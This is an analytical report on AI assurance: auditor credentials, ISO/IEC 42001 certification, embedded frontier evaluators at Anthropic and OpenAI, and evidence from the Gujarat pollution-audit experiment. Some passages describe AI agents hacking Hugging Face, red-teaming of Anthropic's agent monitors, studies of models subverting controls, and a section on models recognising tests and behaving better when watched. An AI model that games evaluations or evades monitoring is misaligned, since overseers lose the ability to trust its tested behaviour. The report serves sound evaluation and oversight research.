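Implementer courses train people to prepare organisations for certification audits, as Mekdam Edutech promises to do in its *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Implementer*. BSI says its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Lead Auditor* equips people both to carry out audits and to help organisations that are working towards a certificate. A good auditor probably should learn both jobs, but the courses are also producing people who may advise one developer and audit the next, as ISO 9001 freelancers do.

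### Does the course predict good audits?

Employers would most like to know whether people who pass a lead-auditor course find more of the problems in what they audit. The IAPP handbook doesn't give a pass rate, and a pass rate alone would not answer this, since a high one can mean an easy exam or well-prepared candidates.

Two studies of other audits suggest that training helps a little. In the factory inspections that Short and colleagues analysed, better-trained teams reported slightly more violations. The South African certification managers, however, audited differently despite their shared training. Both results fit the view that people learn to audit mostly by doing audits, but neither study compared auditors who had passed a lead-auditor course with those who had not.

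British AI assurance firms seem to have reached a similar view. Research for the UK government with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre, found that firms relied on training their own AI auditors because relevant courses were expensive and not practical enough. These firms resemble the buyers who went back to inspecting suppliers themselves. But they may also train their own auditors simply because the trade is young and each firm has its own methods.

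A direct test of the credential would be fairly cheap. An examiner could prepare records for an invented developer of hiring software and plant ten faults in them, such as two software versions that nobody tested and an impact assessment copied from another product. People with and without the credential would then audit the records, and the examiner would count the faults each group found.

### Why Britain chose to certify people first

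In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. It could certify or register the people who do the work, certify the processes they use, such as a method for bias audits, or accredit the firms they work for. It found that some AI assurance certifications already existed, but their quality was hard to judge and none were issued by a UKAS-accredited organisation.

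Certifying processes would make audits by different firms more alike. But assurance firms often combine methods to suit the client, and the best methods are still in dispute, so a certificate could imply agreement that doesn't exist. Certification would also make it harder for firms to switch to better methods as they appeared. The roadmap cites Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, as a warning. In a 2021 survey, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

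Accrediting assurance firms posed a different problem. Their services vary so much that one set of requirements for all of them would be hard to write, and there were few suitable standards. The roadmap suggested that the most feasible option for now might be accredited certification of the firms' own management systems. A buyer who doubted what a management-system certificate proved about an AI developer would then have to rely on the same kind of certificate to judge the auditor.

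The government therefore chose to start with people, probably AI auditors, whose work is more mature than the rest of the field. It also thought a regulated industry body would be premature. Starting with people is reasonable if the main problem is a lack of skill, but it does less to prevent leniency. A certified auditor may record a serious fault in the hiring software, but the auditor's firm, which wants to keep the client, still decides what goes in the report. A personal credential would help with this only if the auditor could lose it for signing a report they knew to be wrong.

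### What practitioners said

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. The study was a joint project of two research and advocacy organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington. Nearly all the interviewees thought certifying professionals or accrediting firms would be useful, but they disagreed about who should do it, and many suggested their own organisation.

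Interviewees agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, an understanding of law, and experience in managing risk. They thought one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all three, and preferred teams of specialists. This is a problem for the British plan, because a certificate for one member is weak evidence about a team. A certified auditor could get a bias audit of the hiring software wrong because they had no statistician to work with, or couldn't explain to the statistician what the law required.

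Interviewees had several doubts about what a credential would prove. One with a stake in certification said that some certificates imply real ability and others "just look nice", and that it is hard to tell which is which. Another thought that people with long experience didn't need a credential. Groves and colleagues point out that a certificate could then become a sign of inexperience, because mostly newcomers would have it. A credential could lose its value this way even while it was still rare, whereas ISO 9001 was weakened by the spread of easy certificates.

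The skills these courses teach may go out of date quickly. One interviewee estimated that evaluating AI agents, which act with little supervision, is "80% non-overlapping" with evaluating earlier generative models. The figure is a guess, but if it is roughly right, an auditor certified on chatbots in 2024 would need to learn much of the job again to evaluate agents in 2026.

An auditor among them also complained that a company could meet some of ISO/IEC 42001's criteria with either very little work or an enormous amount. Auditing well to such a standard requires judging how thoroughly a developer did the work, and multiple-choice questions are a poor way to test that judgement.

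With only 15 interviewees, the study can't show how common these opinions are. Groves and colleagues also acknowledge that the interviewees' interests may have influenced their answers. Most interviewees stood to gain from a recognised profession, so their doubts are more believable than their enthusiasm.

### What the British consortium has done

The government launched its AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the founding members, who include BCS, UKAS, BSI, the Chartered Quality Institute, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Their initial term is one year.

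By the end of that year they are due to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and a statement of the information that assurance providers need from their clients. techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, reported in *One year on* (September 2026) that work on all three was still under way. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* says that people will probably show they follow the code by joining a professional register. A certification scheme would come later, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) names AI auditing as its likely starting point.

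Some members of the consortium have a commercial interest in the framework. BSI sells lead-auditor courses and audits companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and BCS sells memberships and qualifications. These members also know the subject, and a framework written without them might be unusable. The consultants who sat on ISO's committee for quality standards were in much the same position. But the consortium has a duty to promote the industry's growth as well as its quality, and the two will conflict if a demanding exam keeps the number of auditors small.

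For now, the plan also has no penalty for breaking the code. Because the code is voluntary, someone who breaks it could leave the register and carry on auditing. Two people interviewed by Groves and colleagues wanted regulators to act against certified people or firms that break professional norms. In the 1990s, ISO could withhold nothing but its logo, and removal from a voluntary register would be only slightly stronger as a penalty.

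### When credentials will multiply and lose information

Credentials multiply when holding one is worth more than the knowledge it certifies. At least eight bodies already certify people in AI governance or AI auditing, including the six named so far and BABL AI and ForHumanity, which Groves and colleagues mention. If a purchaser's tender asks only for "a certified AI auditor", candidates will tend to choose the quickest certification, and an issuer with a harder exam will lose sales. Such demand may be coming, since techUK reports that investors want evidence of assurance, insurers take it into account, and purchasers increasingly write AI governance into contracts.

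The EU's AI Act gave sellers another argument. From February 2025, Article 4 required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy. It didn't prescribe a course, an exam or a certificate. A duty like this encourages companies to keep proof of attendance, because that is the easiest record to keep. In the 2025 Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed replacing the duty with one that would require the Commission and the member states to encourage AI literacy. A company should read Article 4 as amended before it pays for a course that a seller calls mandatory.

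Easy retakes can also make a pass weaker evidence of competence for employers. Suppose half the candidates are competent and have a 90 percent chance of passing, while the rest have a 40 percent chance. After one attempt, about 69 percent of those who pass are competent. If everyone who fails tries again, the figure falls to 61 percent after two attempts and 56 percent after three. This calculation assumes that people learn nothing between attempts. Retakes do no harm if people study and become competent before trying again. PECB's fee includes a retake within a year, and IAPP candidates can pay to try again after seven days.

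A practical exam would distinguish competent candidates from weak ones more clearly. An examiner could plant faults in a case and see whether the candidate notices, for example, that the developer's test results predate the version on sale. Open-book questions about the clauses would not reveal this. A practical exam would cost more, because a person has to mark it and write new cases as the old ones leak. The extra cost would be justified for people who sign audit reports, but excessive for a manager who only needs to understand one.

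Separating the teacher from the examiner prevents instructors from coaching people on the actual questions. The IAPP has to separate its certification and training departments to keep its privacy credentials accredited, and its instructors can't see the exams. APMG sets the exam itself and has outside firms teach. Separation protects the exam's content better than its difficulty, because the examiner still earns more when more people want the credential. If an issuer published its pass rates, including those for retakes, it would help people notice if the exam was getting easier.

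An expiry date on a credential is useful only if renewal tests the holder's knowledge. The IAPP changes about 10 to 15 percent of its exam content each year. If those changes were random, between 38 and 53 percent of the original content would remain after six years. By then, a holder would have renewed three times by paying the fees and collecting 60 credits, without having to retake the exam. ISACA's credential also renews through continuing education rather than another exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in an American government database of occupations. In a field that changes this fast, a short exam on new material every two years would give employers better evidence of a holder's knowledge than a log of webinars.

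### The case for light credentials

Strict requirements could do more harm than good in a field this young. ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old, so a rule requiring auditors to have ten years' experience of it would exclude everyone. A demanding exam also needs agreed answers, and many points are not yet settled. If the first examiners choose the wrong methods, the auditors they test will learn them. High fees and long courses would also favour large consultancies over small specialist firms, which may know more about testing AI.

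A short course can also be useful without proving much. The valve maker's quality manager might learn in three days what an impact assessment is and what to ask a software supplier. That knowledge is worth having even if every other quality manager takes the same course.

Groves and colleagues recommend a compromise, in which people start with a basic certificate and add separate ones for technical testing, law or a particular industry. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Practitioner* (2024) already describes three levels: Lead Auditor Practitioner, Lead Auditor Professional and Lead Auditor Certified Professional. The risk is that buyers won't know how the levels rank, and few could say which of BSI's three is the lowest.

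## What does the record predict for AI assurance firms, and where does the comparison fail?

Firms that certify ordinary AI businesses will probably repeat most of the faults of ISO 9000 certification, because they work under much the same conditions. The few organisations that evaluate the most capable models work under different conditions. They test the models directly and often charge nothing, but they depend on a handful of developers for access.

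### Five conditions in two markets

Five conditions produced most of the faults in ISO 9000 certification. Many buyers wanted only a certificate for the supplier file, the standard covered processes, clients chose their own auditors, clients knew when the auditors were coming, and penalties were rare. The table shows how far each condition holds for ordinary AI certification, such as the hiring-software developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and for the evaluation of frontier AI.

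| Condition | Ordinary AI certification | Frontier evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers want a badge | Holds where a tender asks only for a certificate | Partly: there is no certificate, but developers have promised to use outside evaluators |
| The standard covers processes | Holds for ISO/IEC 42001, but not for bias audits and other tests | Mostly fails: there is no agreed standard, and evaluators test models as well as procedures |
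| The client chooses the auditor | Holds | Holds, and the developer may also approve individual staff |
| The client knows when the audit is | Holds | Holds, and the model may recognise a test too |
| Penalties are rare | Probably holds, though the scheme is too new to have a record | Holds: evaluators can publish criticism but can't punish anyone |

Frontier evaluation has no equivalent of ISO 9001. Ajeya Cotra worked on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, into how OpenAI's AI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' safety claims are not yet precise enough to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Evaluators therefore have no list of clauses to tick off, which makes the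 usual kind of ceremonial compliance harder but leaves much to their judgement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that without high standards the field could turn into "a checkbox exercise".

### What should happen in ordinary certification

Where buyers want certification as a badge, certificates should become quicker to get. In the United Nations survey in China, the most recently certified organisations were more likely to have got their ISO 9001 certificates within three months of starting work. For ISO/IEC 42001, the share of newly certified developers who needed three months or less should likewise be higher in 2029 than in 2026. The prediction is wrong if that share stays level or falls. A fair comparison would leave out firms that already had another management-system certificate, since they can legitimately extend their existing systems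 quickly.

A standard for processes should improve developers' records more than their products. When researchers first compare certified AI developers with similar uncertified ones, before and after certification, the certified developers should have fuller and more recent risk assessments, but their systems should do only slightly better in independent tests, if at all. This prediction would be wrong if the certified developers' error rates fell by at least 10 percent more than those of the uncertified developers. It is the least certain of the five predictions, because the studies of ISO 9001 hardly measured product quality.

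If clients choose their certifiers, strict certifiers should lose clients. Developers certified in 2025 come up for renewal in 2028. Those that received a major nonconformity should switch certifiers more often than the rest, just as New York drivers were more likely to switch garages after their car failed an emissions test. Accreditation bodies could use certifiers' files to count the switches by the end of 2028. If both groups switch equally often, clients are not leaving certifiers for being strict.

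Announced audits should lead developers to update many of their risk and impact assessments shortly before the audit. Four weeks are about 8 percent of a year, so if staff updated the assessments steadily, about 8 percent of the updates would fall in the four weeks before a yearly audit. Boiral's account of cramming suggests at least twice that. This would be easy to check, because software usually stores the date of each change. A researcher would also need to check whether the text changed, because a governance platform that reminds staff every month to click through an assessment would spread the dates evenly without making anyone think about the risks. A share close to 8 percent, with real changes to the text, would refute the prediction.

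Penalties will probably stay rare, with accreditation bodies suspending or withdrawing an average of fewer than one in fifty ISO/IEC 42001 accreditations a year from 2027 to 2030. New York State acted against its emissions testers at about that rate. A higher rate would refute this prediction, but a low rate would not prove that certifiers were lenient, because penalties would also be rare if nearly all certifiers did good work.

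### AI systems can be tested, but they keep changing

An ISO 9001 auditor can't rerun last March's production with a different operator, but a tester can do something close to this with hiring software by submitting the same application a thousand times and changing only the applicant's age. If the valve maker doubts the developer's certificate, it can pay for such a test without visiting the developer. A second tester can repeat the work and find out whether the first was careless or lenient.

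Evaluators can also test a company's controls by attacking them. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. METR and another organisation, Redwood Research, later did the same at OpenAI. The nearest equivalent at the valve maker would be an auditor slipping cracked castings into a delivery to see whether anyone noticed.

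Evaluators may still depend heavily on what the developer tells them. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days of access to the model and ran few tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Many tests are also too narrow. Davis and colleagues cite a review in which more than 57 percent of the measures for responsible AI covered only the model, and 3 percent covered the full system in which people use it.

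Test results also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model or the software around it. METR published evaluations of two new Claude models three weeks apart in September 2026. A developer that replaced its model every six weeks would go through eight or nine versions between yearly audits.

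This speed is also an argument for auditing processes. If the hiring-software developer does test every version before release, that will still be true of the ninth version, when a bias audit of the first may be worthless. Brundage and colleagues would use both kinds of evidence. They propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the rest. Audit findings would expire when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. Several of them work for evaluators that would get more work under this plan, but audit findings do go out of date, and a three-year certificate does little about that.

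### When someone other than the buyer is harmed

A pump maker that receives leaking valves can complain, return them or visit the factory. This gave ISO 9001 firms some reason to use their quality systems, and suppliers in China complied more fully when customers kept monitoring them. When the valve maker buys hiring software, it is the customer, but the rejected applicants bear the harm. The valve maker may be satisfied with software that wrongly rejects older applicants, because it never sees how well they would have done the job.

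Customers will therefore probably put less pressure on AI assurance to be accurate than they did on ISO 9001 certification. The effect will probably vary by product. A bank loses money when its fraud-detection software makes mistakes, so it has more reason than an employer buying hiring software to insist on a strict audit.

Harm to outsiders can also prompt investigations by people who don't benefit from a certificate, such as regulators, journalists and lawyers. The New York State Comptroller's staff had nothing to gain from clean bias audits, and they found problems that the city had missed. But these investigators usually start looking after the harm, often years later, while a pump maker may notice the first faulty batch.

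### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Frontier developers made new promises about outside evaluation in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

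Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees can use the company's internal tools, equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. These redactions are supposed to be narrow, and Anthropic can't veto a report (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

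Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, but it is hard to call METR operationally independent when it works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment and with Anthropic's permission.

OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors:

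- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.
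- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Part of Goodfire's task is to help debug the training it examines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Under the ISO rules on impartiality, a certification body could not both give a client this kind of help and assess the results. OpenAI may benefit a great deal from the help, but outsiders should give Goodfire's findings less weight than those of an assessor that only assesses.

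Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report, and its protocols provide for delays before publication. Transluce may disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings.

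But Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before releasing it. The public could therefore read a favourable report on the released models while the board's committee had a worrying one on an internal model.

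Apollo Research's terms bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, according to an explanation from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo can still reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. This could bring back a demand for badges. If a company promises only to work with independent evaluators, an evaluator with six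 weeks and limited access may satisfy that promise as well as one without those limits.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had since appeared.

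METR assessed the August report in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the public version of the report, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Only someone who could read the private version would have noticed the difference between the two.

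METR also made its own estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress, which took eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

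Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, especially to anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. But Cotra had argued six weeks earlier that evaluators should publish enough evidence for outside scientists to judge the evaluators too, so that developers would find it harder to get away with using friendly ones. Without that evidence, the public has to trust METR much as a pump maker has to trust a certification body.

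METR at least tells readers the terms of its evaluations, which varied a good deal within a few months. For the September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit METR's text. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic made no redactions. In November, Anthropic could only redact, and METR could disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore learn little from the words "reviewed by METR" unless they also know the terms.

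### Dependence on access

The inequality for when leniency is profitable compares the fees a certifier could lose with the likely penalty. METR has no fees from Anthropic to lose, and it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months before August 2026, but it could lose access. A certification body that loses the valve maker may still have hundreds of other clients. METR's pilot assessment in early 2026 covered only four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), so losing one would have removed a quarter of the companies assessed.

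METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about how this affected the pilot. The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could withdraw partway through without METR disclosing it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left, just as New York job seekers can't tell why an employer has published no audit. METR also contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced such judgements.

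Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably bar people with such ties from an audit. The objection about authority is the strongest, and it undermines Amodei's comparison with banks, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

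Still, METR's published criticism is better evidence of independence than most certification bodies could offer. In its May review, METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and a few months later Anthropic gave it more access. Dismissing a well-known evaluator after a bad report would also attract attention, whereas an ISO 9001 client can change certifier without anyone noticing. In both of its reviews on automated research, however, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low. That conclusion may well have been right, but neither review shows what would happen if METR found the risk to be high and Anthropic disagreed.

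If access affects evaluators as fees affected certifiers, the evaluators that publish the harshest findings should get less access in the next round. This should be visible by the end of 2027, because Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI will be over by then and Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment early that year. It would count against the prediction if the harshest critics keep their access or get more, as METR did at Anthropic. With so few evaluators and developers, though, one or two cases could not settle it.

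### Models that recognise a test

The certified firms in Quebec could cram because they knew when the auditor was coming. A model may recognize a test without notice, from an artificial-looking file or an oddly worded instruction, and then behave better than it would in ordinary use. Some models write in their reasoning that a task may be a test, and work by Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that such awareness affects how models behave. Apollo Research gives this as one reason why testing only the finished model is not enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

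Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of ordinary tasks but in only 1 percent of those it believes are tests, and it recognises 80 percent of an evaluator's tests. The evaluator will find misbehaviour in 1.8 percent of tests, little more than a third of the rate in ordinary tasks. But a model that mentions it might be in a test does not necessarily behave differently. Evaluators have to compare how it behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't, which gets harder if the model writes down less of its reasoning.

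Companies that crammed for an ISO 9001 audit at least ended up with calibrated gauges, but a model that behaves well only during a test leaves no such benefit. However, evaluators with enough access can examine records of what a model did when nobody was testing it. METR's review of OpenAI's training run and Apollo Research's work on internal use both include this kind of evidence. The research on ISO 9001 lacked a close equivalent, visits to companies on ordinary working days.

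If models behave better when they recognise a test, evaluators should find more misbehaviour in records of real use than in tests of similar tasks. The tasks need to be similar because many tests deliberately tempt the model to misbehave, which would raise the rate in tests. Equal rates in assessments published by the end of 2027 would suggest the comparison with announced audits is less worrying than it looks.

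## Would auditors be more truthful if clients did not choose and pay them?

Auditors would probably be more truthful, at least where someone can re-measure what they reported. The best evidence comes from pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. In a field experiment there, factories lost the power to choose and pay their auditors, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. But the experiment also introduced back-checks and, later, bonuses for accuracy, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose and paid the auditors.

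### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court ordered third-party audits after farmers sued the state over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). From 1996, each highly polluting plant had to have an audit every year. The plants in the later experiment, mostly textile makers, hired private audit firms, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

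Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all told them the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

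### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on all 473 plants that needed such an audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For the auditors of the treated plants, four things changed over the two years of the experiment, 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
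- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

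Treated plants could no longer switch auditors, which removed most of the auditors' profit from leniency, and the back-checks made false reports much easier to detect.

To measure how truthful auditors were under the old system, Duflo and colleagues had the same colleges back-check a sample of the comparison plants towards the end of the second year. They didn't tell the auditors beforehand that this might happen, and they didn't pass the results to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay.

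### What the auditors reported

The law limited dust in chimney gases to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 percent of the comparison plants met this limit, and that 73 percent were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. If plants had been keeping their emissions just within the limit, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster. Auditors were evidently making up figures that would pass without standing out.

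| | Comparison plants | Treated plants |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The bottom row is the best summary of false reporting, because it covers eight pollutants and allows for any real difference between the two groups of plants. The new system removed about four fifths of the false reports, but auditors working under it still reported suspiciously many dust readings just below the limit.

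The improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treated plants than at the others. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings with the back-checks, the errors were also smaller at treated plants, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

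### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants than at the comparison plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution hardly changed. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that fall in water pollution would be about 61 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit.

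The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters and were still over the limit afterwards. These plants also had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator ordered a plant's power cut off or warned that it would close the plant in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

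The average effect depends heavily on a few very dirty comparison plants. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were real, including those plants' long records of violations. They also estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

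### Which part did the work?

The treated plants got all the reforms together. Duflo and colleagues had only 473 plants, too few to test each reform separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business despite the back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. If nobody checked their work, auditors could keep a higher fee or hand part of it back to the plant.

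Some evidence hints at the effects of individual parts of the treatment. During the first year, reported pollution at treated plants fell steadily, probably because the plants were cleaning up. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began. The timing suggests that the bonuses helped make reports more accurate, though something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at comparison plants, perhaps because they began to expect checks there too.

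Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. The regulator's leadership approved the reforms in 2012 but had to wait for the High Court, so they took effect in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and J-PAL says plants pay a fixed cost for the audit. But 3ie found that by 2019 officials were still only reading the reports, and the regulator had not introduced the on-site back-checks that would have shown whether auditors were telling the truth. A former official said the regulator had taken up the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL describes any test of how well the reduced scheme works.

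Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes and dropped them. Neither had an existing system of third-party auditors to reform. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment for environmental audits but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, so it isn't clear how widely random assignment will apply in practice.

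A reform in Italy provides a better test of choice alone. Until 2011, mayors picked the auditors who examined their own towns' finances. The national government then replaced this with random assignment (Vannutelli 2022, *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*). The reform was part of an austerity package whose other measures applied everywhere at once, but each town switched to random assignment only when its current auditor's term ended (Accounting Today, *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*). Vannutelli could therefore compare towns that had switched with those that had not yet done so.

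Towns with randomly assigned auditors ran better budget surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more tax. The effect was largest where the mayor had been most likely to have improper influence over the auditor. Better finances are what one would expect if auditors had started objecting to things they used to let pass, though they don't prove that the auditors' reports became more truthful.

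Evidence on financial auditors is thinner. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, noted that hardly anyone had studied the effects of letting clients hire and fire their auditors, apart from an experiment by Mayhew and Pike in 2004. South Korea has since provided a large case, under a 2019 rule that lets a company choose its auditor for six years before the regulator appoints one for three. Kim and Kim found that the rule was associated with better financial reporting, which they judged mainly by how much companies smoothed their earnings from year to year. This measure is indirect, and Korean companies have disputed similar evidence, arguing in Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* that appointed auditors might merely be allowing fewer legitimate ways of presenting the accounts.

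### What could a second AI auditor measure again?

The Gujarat reform worked because a second inspector could put a probe in the same chimney ten days later and compare the reading with the first. Some AI audits produce results that a second auditor could check this way, but others don't.

| What the audit reports | What a second auditor could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An impact ratio for hiring software | Calculate it again from the same applicant records | The employer may have withheld the same records from both auditors |
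| A benchmark score | Run the same test on the same version of the model | The developer may not have kept that version, and scores vary a little by chance |
| A weakness found by attacking the system | Repeat the attack | If the first auditor reported no weakness, repeating the same attacks may miss it too |
| A claim that the developer tested every version | Compare the test records with the list of releases | Someone may have written the records afterwards |
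| A judgement that governance is adequate | Make another judgement | Honest auditors may disagree |

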